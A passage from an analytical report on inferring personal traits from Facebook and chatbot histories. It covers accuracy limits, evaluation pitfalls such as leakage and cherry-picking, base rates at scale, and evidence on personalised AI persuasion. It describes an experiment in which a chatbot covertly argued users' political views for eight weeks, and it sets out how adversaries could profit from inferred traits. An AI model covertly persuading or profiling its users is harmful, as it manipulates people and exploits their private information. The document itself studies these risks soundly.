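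Correcting for noise in the questionnaire is reasonable, because the attacker wants to know the person's character rather than their questionnaire answers. Correcting for noise in the guess is harder to justify when measuring a threat, because a real attacker has to act on the noisy guess. If the correction covered only the questionnaire, the extraversion score with 500 users would be about 0.30, whichever of the two reliabilities is the questionnaire's.

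Because questionnaires are noisy, even perfect guesses of a trait would correlate imperfectly with questionnaire scores. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is 0.84 for a reliability of 0.70 and 0.88 for 0.77. The observed correlations for personality are mostly below 0.5, so unreliable questionnaires can't be the main reason they are low.

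A well-known result seems to contradict this. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted openness from Facebook Likes with a correlation of 0.43. When people took the same questionnaire twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50. The researchers concluded that a user's Likes were roughly as informative as their own test score.

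That is fair as a comparison between two imperfect measures, but an attacker could do better than 0.50. Both sittings of the questionnaire contain noise, and a perfect guess would not. If 0.50 is a good measure of the questionnaire's reliability, a perfect guess would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the score from one sitting. An attacker at 0.43 therefore still has considerable room to improve.

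The length of the questionnaire may also have affected the result for 10,000 users. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014), Facebook users could choose a version with between 20 and 100 statements, and 1,943 people in the test sample took the longest one. Soni and colleagues tested openness on 1,943 people from the same data, so these are probably the same people. If the 0.511 for openness also comes from them, part of the rise from 0.384 may be due to a longer, more precise questionnaire, in which case the gain from extra users is even smaller.

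Noise in the training labels matters less as the dataset grows, because errors across thousands of questionnaires partly cancel out. A provider could therefore learn to guess the underlying trait more accurately than any test against a short, noisy questionnaire would show.

### Studies with tens of thousands of people

Researchers had large labelled samples long before anyone studied chatbot histories. Most came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered people personality tests and asked whether researchers could use their data. About 4.5 million people installed it between 2007 and 2012.

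Kosinski and colleagues had data on 58,466 users of the app, who averaged 170 Likes each, and personality scores for 54,373 of them. They compressed each person's Likes to 100 numbers and trained simple linear models on these. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three traits. For age it was 0.75.

Some of their other results depend on much smaller groups. They had information on drug use for 856 people and on parents' separation for 766, not many more than the ETH study had. Predictions of whether parents had stayed together had an AUC of 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5.

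Schwartz and colleagues collected 309 million words of Facebook posts from just under 75,000 people and trained their models on three quarters of those people. They reached 0.42 for openness, 0.38 for extraversion and 0.84 for age, and predicted gender with 91.9% accuracy. On the same people, a standard word list used by psychologists, which sorts words into 64 categories, gave only 0.27 for extraversion and 78.4% for gender. Counting the actual words and phrases and grouping them into topics therefore improved the results considerably without adding more users.

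The extraversion result gives another check on the straight-line forecast. The line through the results for 100 and 500 users predicts a corrected correlation of 0.80 with about 54,500 people in the training set. Schwartz and colleagues' correlation was 0.38, or about 0.52 after the same correction. They used a different, older method, and a newer one might have done better, but it would have needed to do much better to reach 0.80.

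When a study is said to use a large dataset, it helps to check what was counted and how the data were used. *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* (Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, 2022) predicted personality from job applicants' written answers in online interviews. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* credits the study with more than 3 million interview transcripts, but the 3 million were individual answers from 505,013 applicants, and the researchers used them only to adapt a language model to the way people write in interviews.

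About 58,000 applicants also filled in a questionnaire measuring six personality traits, most of them close to the Big Five. Many applicants answered questions about only some of the traits, so the number with scores ranged from 8,317 for honesty-humility to 23,293 for extraversion. The average correlation was 0.37. Simpler methods that hadn't learned from the 3 million answers averaged 0.33 and 0.34, so the extra text and a more advanced model together added only about 0.03 to the better of these results.

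*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), one of two larger Likes studies, used data from 86,220 volunteers and reported an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgements by the volunteers' friends. The correlation is well above the 2013 results, but the questionnaire had 100 statements instead of 20, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of having more people.

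Bin Tareaf, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automatic Personality Prediction Using Facebook Like Categories*, used a dataset of more than 738,000 users and reported distinguishing emotionally stable from unstable people in 81% of cases. That figure can't be compared with a correlation, and it depends on where the researchers divided the two groups. Schwartz and colleagues note that some studies leave out people with middle scores, which makes the task much easier. A real attacker can't do this because they don't know in advance who those people are.

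Chatbot studies from the past two years have returned to samples of hundreds of people. No published study of chatbot conversations has personality scores for nearly as many people as the Facebook studies had, so nobody outside the chatbot companies has seen how accuracy changes as samples of chatbot users grow to that size.

### More text from each person

A longer history of the target's own conversations can reveal things about the target that data from other users can't, however many users are added. Each added conversation also tends to improve accuracy less than the one before, though the pattern differs between traits.

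Kosinski and colleagues tested this on 500 people who each had at least 300 Likes. They gave their models between 1 and 300 randomly selected Likes from each person, so differences between heavy and light users couldn't affect the result. Even one Like made the guesses somewhat better than chance. More Likes improved accuracy further, but each added less than the one before.

The 2015 study showed the same pattern by comparing the computer with people who knew the user. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 Likes to judge personality better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227. An attacker could therefore do better than a colleague with a small fraction of the average user's Likes, but would need more Likes than the average user had to do better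 than a spouse.

Zaman and Garimella's results show similar diminishing returns for inferring a user's country from ChatGPT histories. Doubling the text from the first 5% of a history to the first 10% raised Llama's accuracy by 9 points. The next doubling, to 20%, added between 5 and 6 points, the one to 40% added 4, and the one to 80% added 3.

Zhu and colleagues cut their interviews to different lengths and found that more text didn't always improve guesses about personality. Soni and colleagues found that longer histories helped HaRT predict a person's next words. The gain was large when the history doubled from roughly 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and smaller when it doubled from 4,000. They didn't test whether longer histories improved guesses about personality.

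### How much room is left for each trait

Large gains from more data are most plausible for age and gender. With 500 labelled users, Ganesan and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.73 for age and an F1 of 0.82 for gender. With tens of thousands, HaRT reached a correlation of 0.868 for age, and Schwartz and colleagues identified gender correctly for 91.9% of users. A provider can also get labels for these traits much more easily than for personality. However, the best scores are already high, which leaves little room for further improvement.

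Personality scores have more room to rise but have risen much less. These are the observed correlations in three of the large studies:

| Trait | Facebook Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Facebook posts (Schwartz and colleagues) | Job interviews (Dai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | At most 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
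| Neuroticism (emotionality in the interviews) | At most 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | At most 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The similarity between the columns supports the idea of a low ceiling. The studies used different data and methods, and each had thousands of labelled people for every trait, yet the results were near 0.4 for openness and extraversion and near 0.3 for agreeableness. A meta-analysis summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found similar averages across social media studies, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

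Dai and colleagues predicted agreeableness much less accurately than conscientiousness, even though they had agreeableness scores for more people (15,683 versus 12,524), so a shortage of labels doesn't explain the differences in accuracy between traits. People may reveal less about their agreeableness in a job interview, where everyone has a reason to sound pleasant.

Psychologists have long used a rule of thumb that behaviour rarely predicts personality with a correlation above 0.3 to 0.4. Schwartz and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both mention this limit, but their best results slightly exceed it, and Soni and colleagues' openness score is about 0.45 without the correction. The rule summarises what researchers had usually achieved and is not a proven maximum.

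The strongest evidence that accuracy isn't capped at a low level comes from studies that used a different kind of text. The assessing chatbot at Columbia reached an average correlation of 0.443 from 15 messages per person, without any labelled users. Schwartz and colleagues averaged 0.35 across the same five traits after training on tens of thousands of people with about 4,100 words each. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, likewise describes earlier results from interviews and other long conversations as better than those from social media. However, Zhu and colleagues got weak results from interviews, so an interview isn't always enough.

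Personality correlations from ordinary chatbot histories may level off at 0.3 to 0.45, as they do for Facebook posts, or they may go higher, because people discuss problems with a chatbot that they would never post for their friends. More labelled users are most likely to improve accuracy for openness and extraversion. For agreeableness, a provider would probably gain more accuracy by having its chatbot ask a few good questions than by collecting another 50,000 questionnaires.

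## How a small study can overstate accuracy

In several fields, larger studies report lower accuracies, even though a classifier trained on more people should be at least as accurate as one trained on fewer. The best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers train classifiers to recognise a diagnosis from brain scans and other measurements, often using data from fewer than 100 people. There are too few studies of chatbot conversations for a similar comparison, but some use similar methods, so their accuracies could be too high for the same reasons. If so, those accuracies aren't a lower bound on what a provider could achieve.

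### Accuracy that falls as studies grow

*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic people from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

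The pattern is weaker but still present for other conditions. For classifiers that use brain scans, *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* gives correlations of −0.59 for a first episode of psychosis and −0.41 for established schizophrenia. *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry* cites an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu that found −0.43 for ADHD, −0.34 for schizophrenia and −0.32 for depression. (The result for depression just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

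A 2018 competition gives a more direct comparison because everyone worked on the same problem. About 170 people in 49 teams tried to distinguish depressed people from healthy ones using brain scans from 2,240 participants. The teams scored between 60% and 65% on a large separate test set, while many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (2021), Flint, Cearns and colleagues used the competition data to find out why. They trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on random groups of different sizes. Its accuracy was about 61%, but in groups of 20 it ranged from 35% to 95%. It reached 70% or more in 30% of those groups, close to the roughly 28% expected from random sampling alone.

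They also trained classifiers on small groups and tested all of them on the same 300 people. No classifier trained on 20 people scored above 69%, so the inflated scores came from small test sets. A chatbot study that trains on few labelled users probably produces a worse classifier than a provider would, which is consistent with treating its accuracy as a lower bound. But testing on few users can make the measured accuracy higher than the true accuracy.

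### Sampling error

Suppose researchers have 668 users, as the ETH Zurich team did, and hold back a fifth of them, or 134, for testing. Their classifier sorts these users into three levels of extraversion and is right about half of them. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{134}} = 0.50 \pm 0.085$$

The classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41.5% to 58.5%. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

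The sample size in this formula should be the number of users, because one person's chats aren't independent evidence. Using the roughly 12,500 chats that 134 users might supply would shrink the margin to 0.9 points and make the result look almost ten times as precise as it is.

Sampling error is as likely to make a score too low as too high. An unusually low score is still a valid lower bound, though not a very informative one. The errors become one-sided when researchers choose which scores to report.

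### The best of many results

Suppose the researchers test five traits in each of ten conversation topics, and that none of the 50 classifiers has learned anything. With three equal groups, each classifier has a one-in-three chance of being right about any user. On a test set of 134, its score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{134}} \approx 0.041$$

or 4.1 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 50 useless classifiers would therefore score about 33.3 + 2.25 × 4.1, or 42.5%. Researchers could accurately describe this as a 27% improvement on the baseline. Two or three of the 50 would also beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. Real classifiers that share test users wouldn't be fully independent, which would lower the expected maximum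 somewhat.

The effect is larger for topics that few people discuss. If only 50 test users had talked about each topic, the best useless classifier would score about 48%, the lowest accuracy consistent with the 44% relative gain that Cögendez and colleagues highlight for extraversion. With 134 test users per topic, useless classifiers would produce a score that high in only one or two of every hundred such studies, so the strength of that result depends heavily on how many users were tested.

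Researchers can also inflate a score by testing a classifier, adjusting it and testing it again on the same people. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) cites evidence that this inflation can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of times researchers reuse the test set and $n$ is the sample size. At that rate, reusing the test set four times as often would double the inflation, and a sample four times as large would halve it.

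Selection also happens between research teams, since a team with a disappointing result is less likely to publish it. Saidi and colleagues modelled both problems together and tried to recover the accuracy that classifiers would reach with unlimited data. They then compared their estimates with large studies that weren't in the original reviews:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Large study | Sample size |
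|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The results of the large studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fell within the estimated ranges, but the autism result fell below its range. Saidi and colleagues suggest that a better classifier might improve the autism result. Alternatively, their method may have removed too little of the bias. It is hard to correct for bias in published results when nobody knows how many failed attempts went unpublished.

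### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training. In a chatbot study, the most obvious cause is splitting the data by chat. If researchers randomly assign 80% of all chats to training, someone with 93 chats will have about 74 in the training set and 19 in the test set. The classifier may learn that whoever writes about visa forms, swimming lessons and lifting patients is introverted. It can then get the other 19 right by recognising the person, without learning anything about how introverts write.

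A provider would gain nothing from this ability, because it already knows the traits of the users in its training data and wants to guess the traits of everyone else.

Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, tested how well a model could predict mood just by recognizing the person. They had 2,368 daily mood questionnaires from 27 people, together with those people's messages and social media posts. When they put days from the same person in both the training and test data, a model that used the text accounted for 25% to 48% of the variation in three mood scores. A model given only an ID for each person, and no text, accounted for 50% to 66%, because some people are usually happier than others.

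Tsakalidis and colleagues also had classifiers label days as high or low in mood or stress. Classifiers trained on the same person's other days were right 81% of the time on average. On people absent from the training data, they were right 42% to 50% of the time, no better than always choosing the more common label. The researchers were partly checking their own earlier work, and more than half of the previous studies they listed had also trained and tested on data from the same people. Leakage could be even worse for personality, because a person's questionnaire score is the same for every chat, while mood changes from day to day.

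How much leakage inflates a score depends on the task and the method. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites an inflation of 5 to 10 percentage points in tests of authorship. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares two methods for detecting false answers that a language model gives about scientists. When questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides of the split, one method's AUC rose from 0.765 to 0.904, while the other's rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. (The larger gap may partly reflect a second difference in how the researchers ran the test.)

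Separating the training and test sets by user can also show that an apparent improvement doesn't generalise. *Big Five Personality Trait Prediction from Text Using Language Technologies*, a master's thesis at Leiden (Fan, 2024), used about 10,000 Facebook posts from only 250 people. Adding artificial posts written by GPT-4 improved the test results, but the model still overfitted when Fan evaluated it on people who weren't in the training data.

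Splitting by user doesn't prevent every leak. Suppose researchers use all 668 users to pick the 100 words most closely related to extraversion before setting aside a test group. Some of those words will be on the list because they happened to match the test users' scores. Vabalas and colleagues demonstrated this kind of problem with random numbers, on which no classifier should be right more than half the time. When they chose features and settings using the same data they later tested the classifier on, the measured accuracy was too high, noticeably so even with 1,000 cases. Choosing features this way inflated the accuracy considerably more than tuning the settings did.

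Choosing features before splitting the data is still a common mistake, as the systematic review *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* found.

Copies of the same text cause another leak. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) describes a collection where a post and its altered copies could be split between the training and test data. The researchers fixed this by keeping each post with its copies, but 0.37% of the test posts still closely matched something in the training data, mostly because people had reposted texts or used templates. Chatbot users also share prompt templates, so researchers should check for duplicates even when no user appears in both sets.

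### Volunteers who differ from other users

A study can avoid all of these errors and still give a misleading floor if its volunteers are unlike the people the provider wants to profile. Suppose researchers recruit through a site for paid online tasks, where 80% of users under 25 ask a chatbot about coursework, compared with 10% of older users. If half of the volunteers are under 25, an attacker who guesses "under 25" for everyone who mentions coursework and "25 or over" for everyone else will be right 85% of the time. Now suppose only 40% of the provider's users under 25 ask about coursework, because more of them work full-time. The same rule will be right 65% of the time there, even if nothing else differs.

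Differences in recruitment may also explain part of the pattern in the medical studies. Schnack and Kahn suggested that patients in small samples tend to be more alike, according to *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry*. A small, uniform group of patients may be easier to distinguish from healthy people, in which case a classifier's high accuracy could be correct for that group but too high for patients in general.

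A model's score can depend heavily on who takes part in the study. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, the model's weighted F1 for gender was 12 points higher among the 212 Indians who also donated their search histories than among all the volunteers. But 82% of those 212 people were men, which raised the baseline by about 22 points, so the model improved on the baseline by less than it did among all the volunteers.

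### What restores the lower bound

Researchers can answer most of these objections by measuring accuracy more carefully. They can prevent the main kind of leakage by putting all of a user's chats on one side of the split, and by choosing features and settings with the training users only. If they can't spare many users for testing, they can use nested cross-validation, in which they test on each group of users in turn, each time building a new classifier from scratch on the rest. Vabalas and colleagues found that this gave unbiased scores at every sample size they tried. Testing on all 668 users this way would shrink the margin around 50% from 8.5 points to about 3.8.

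Researchers who run many tests can require stronger evidence from each. For 50 tests, a simple correction lowers the significance threshold from the usual 5% to 0.1%. A classifier with three equal groups and 134 test users would then need to score about 47% to count as better than chance. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, makes it harder to hide unsuccessful attempts. Replication on a new population exposes results that depended on unusual volunteers, luck or leakage.

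The main conversation studies have some of these protections. Zaman and Garimella's study and the Columbia paper *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* both used zero-shot inference, so there were no training users whose chats could leak into the test set, and the model could be tested on every volunteer. Zaman and Garimella also compared their results with two baselines and tested people from four countries, which partly substitutes for replication, although everyone came through the same recruitment site. Their main table of F1 scores has no confidence intervals.

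The Columbia researchers reported results for all five traits and all three chatbots, so readers can see the weak correlations as well as the strong ones. Their volunteers were all American. The ETH Zurich classifiers did learn from labelled users, so it matters more how the researchers divided those users and whether they corrected for multiple tests. Their abstract covers neither point, so anyone who wants to treat the 61% accuracy as a lower bound would need to check both in the paper's methods.

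### Using a lower confidence limit

When researchers have measured accuracy without leakage, on suitable users, they can calculate a floor that allows for sampling error:

$$\text{floor} = \hat{p} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ is the number of test users. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the only concern is that the true accuracy might be lower than the measured accuracy. In about 95% of studies, the true accuracy will be above this limit.

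For the classifier that was correct for about half of 134 users, the floor is about 43%. If that result was the best of 50, the multiplier rises to about 3.09 and the floor falls to 37%, not far above the 33% baseline.

Larger test sets lose much less. These are the limits for Zaman and Garimella's volunteers, calculated from the accuracies given earlier:

| Trait | Always the commonest value | Measured accuracy | Lower limit |
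|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% | 79% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% | 74% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% | 49% |

All three floors are well above the baseline, so chance is a poor explanation for these results.

A study with a lower score can have a higher lower limit if it has more participants. For extraversion, the Tartu researchers found a correlation of 0.58 with 33 people, and the Columbia researchers found 0.54 with at least about 90. A similar calculation for correlations gives a lower limit of about 0.35 for Tartu and at least 0.40 for Columbia.

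## What an uncertain guess is worth across millions of users

How useful an adversary's guesses are depends on their accuracy, how rare the trait is, how many people the adversary targets and what it wants to do with the results. A reliable lower limit on accuracy therefore isn't enough to judge their usefulness.

### A rare trait among a million users

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users have a gambling problem. A classifier reads everyone's conversations, flags 80% of the users who have the problem and correctly clears 90% of the rest. Among a million users, the results are:

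| | Gambling problem | No gambling problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 98,000 | 114,000 |
| Cleared | 4,000 | 882,000 | 886,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 114,000 flags are right, or 14%. In general,

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

where $p$ is the share of users with the trait, $s$ is the share of them that the classifier flags, and $c$ is the share of other users that it clears. Most of the flags are wrong because users without the problem outnumber those with it by 49 to 1. If half of all users had the trait, the same classifier's flags would be right 89% of the time.

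The people on the classifier's list are seven times as likely to have a gambling problem as the average user, even though the classifier's overall accuracy is only 89.8%. Always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time, but it wouldn't find anyone.

A stranger who picked a name from the list and assumed that person had a gambling problem would be wrong about six times in seven. This error rate is little comfort to users who do have the problem, since four in five of them are on the list.

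### Who can use such a list

An online casino could make money from these guesses. Suppose an ad costs one cent per person and earns the casino an average of 20 cents from each problem gambler who sees it and nothing from anyone else. Showing the ad to all million users would cost $10,000 and bring in $4,000. Showing it to the 114,000 flagged users would cost $1,140 and bring in $3,200. A charity that treats gambling addiction could save money in the same way. Fraudsters who send cheap messages in bulk can also tolerate many wrong guesses.

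A blackmailer can't threaten to reveal a gambling problem that the victim doesn't have. An employer trying to avoid hiring gamblers would reject six suitable applicants for every gambler it rejected, though it might never discover the mistakes.

Adversaries who need certainty can still use the list to decide whom to investigate. They would have to check about seven people to find each problem gambler, instead of 50. They could also look for a second sign, such as payments to betting sites. If that sign had the same error rates as the classifier, and the two made errors independently, a person flagged by both would have a 57% chance of being a problem gambler. A third such sign would raise the chance to 91%. Running a second language model on the same conversations would help much less, because the two models would probably make many of the same mistakes.

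### AI persuasion with and without personal data

Besides finding the right people, someone could use guessed traits to try to persuade them. The large-scale propaganda that Desmarais mentions would be more dangerous if knowing someone's personality made it easier to change their mind.

AI can be very persuasive without personal data. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that language models changed political views more than standard campaign ads did. To measure what personal data adds, researchers have to compare an AI message tailored to the recipient with one that isn't.

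*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such comparison. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. Without personalisation, a conversation moved people's agreement by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points, about 5% of that effect, and no version of it added more than one point.

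These models received each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also learned from nine facts such as age, gender and party. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, later traced AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the amount of information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. If persuasion depends mostly on information, a person's age or personality may not matter much.

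*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. In its experiments, GPT-4 argued about immigration with 1,862 Americans and about teachers' political views with another 1,819. Every approach moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. But the experiments were designed to detect differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a gain of 0.43.

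*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found a much larger benefit. Its 900 participants debated an issue for about ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% when it had them and by 22% when it didn't. The smaller increase could have been due to chance.

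The 81% therefore combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of personalisation. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an increase in the odds of about 49% from personalisation. That is still substantial, but each kind of debate was held only 150 times, and the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and choosing an argument that suits the listener may matter more when there is room for only a few.

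### Messages matched to personality

Most of these experiments used demographic facts, but personality might be more useful. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a paper on trust in chatbots, cites the argument that personalisation needs richer psychological information, such as personality traits or moral values.

The best-known evidence predates chatbots. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested Facebook ads that reached about 3.5 million people. Ads matched to people's extraversion or openness produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ads. The researchers inferred these traits from pages people had liked, so this is one of the few tests that used guesses. But Facebook's own system helped decide who saw each ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

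ChatGPT let researchers produce matched messages much more cheaply. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found in seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, that ChatGPT's matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed people political ads that matched their level of openness to varying degrees. People rated better-matched ads as slightly more persuasive. The effect was less than half as large for ads that ChatGPT had rewritten as for the original ads. The researchers estimated that improving the match from typical to perfect would persuade another 2,490 out of every 100,000 people. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad above the middle of a five-point scale, which is a much weaker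 effect than changing their vote.

Warnings may not offer much protection. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested pop-up warnings in three studies, and personality-matched ads kept a persuasive advantage despite them (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

More recent results are mixed. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) gave a language model people's Big Five scores and found no detectable improvement in how people rated individual messages. But people who received a larger share of messages written using their scores found the messages more personalised and appropriate overall.

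In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI discuss election-fraud claims with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. In both versions, the AI responded to the particular claim each person had made. A chatbot can do this without guessing anything about the user, so inferring traits may add less.

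### When the guess is wrong

Researchers usually ask participants for their traits, so most trials measure the value of nearly correct information. An adversary who has to guess the traits will gain less and may do worse than with a generic message.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring political messages to a person's attributes makes them more persuasive. The trial had over 8,000 participants, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and used messages that GPT-4 wrote about four political issues. Messages tailored to a person's real attributes moved opinions by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 3.12 for messages tailored to false attributes and 6.20 for generic messages. The difference between generic and correctly tailored messages could have been due to chance,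 but the difference between generic and wrongly tailored messages was statistically significant.

Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't help either. MIT News reports a similar result from a 2023 study of political ads, in which targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several. So someone who can infer ten traits may gain little more from them than someone who knows only one.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that better models or methods might make personalisation work, and describe their finding as a possible lower bound. But the bound is very weak, since any advertiser can ignore the traits and send the generic message.

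*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested donation appeals matched to people's age, gender, politics and religiosity. It also tested appeals written for the opposite kind of person, so a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might see one meant for an older, right-wing, religious man. The mismatched appeals did worse in one study, with 658 people, and the matched appeals did better in the other, with 642. People were dividing a bonus of only ten cents, so larger donations might follow a different pattern.

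A simple model shows roughly how much an uncertain personality guess is worth. Suppose an advertiser has one ad for introverts and another for extraverts, and the benefit of a matched ad is proportional to how far the person's extraversion is from average. If extraversion scores and guesses both follow a bell curve, choosing the ad from a guess with correlation $r$ gives a fraction $r$ of the benefit of knowing the person's true score. With the Columbia experiment's average correlations, that would be 44% for the assessing chatbot and 12% for the assistant.

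When a trait is rare, the adversary has to be more careful. The casino can profitably show an ordinary ad to its 114,000 flagged users. But an ad that openly addressed people with a gambling problem would be wrong about 98,000 of them and might offend many of the rest.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot provider could also try to influence users during ordinary conversations without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. The voters first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight, some used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the second group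 had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about the policy.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% interval for the covert effect is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

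This is partly because users rarely gave the chatbot an opportunity to raise basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. When the chatbot raised the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

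Having more opportunities to persuade someone didn't seem to increase the chatbot's influence. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give it the most opportunities. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group's views moved no further. In this case, a provider could have predicted from the chat logs whom it would reach most often without gaining any extra influence.

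The covert group was also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers.

The trial didn't test whether inferred traits make covert persuasion more effective. Participants had told the researchers their views on basic income, and nobody received arguments chosen to suit a guessed personality, age or income. If personalisation increased the effect by the same 5% as in the British experiments, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the 1-point shift. It might add more if a provider used years of conversations to choose each argument, but no published trial has tested that.

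Personalisation could also affect people in ways that a survey of political views would miss. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information, which could affect how much a provider learns about them.

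### Pricing, fraud, screening and exposure

Companies and criminals have used guesses about people in other ways for years. The documented cases below didn't involve chatbot conversations, but chat histories could support the same uses.

- **Pricing.** In 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the travel site Orbitz was showing more expensive hotels to Mac users, having found that they spent up to 30% more a night. Orbitz didn't charge them more for the same room. A wrong guess costs a company very little here, because the customer can still choose a cheaper hotel.
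- **Fraud.** In 2021, the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US criminal case over data on more than 30 million people that its employees had sold to fraudsters. It had used statistical models to choose the names. The fraudsters sent mass mailings, so they could profit even if most of the people on a list ignored them.
- **Screening.** The data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle US charges that it had sold personal profiles to employers and recruiters without taking the legally required steps to ensure that they were accurate.
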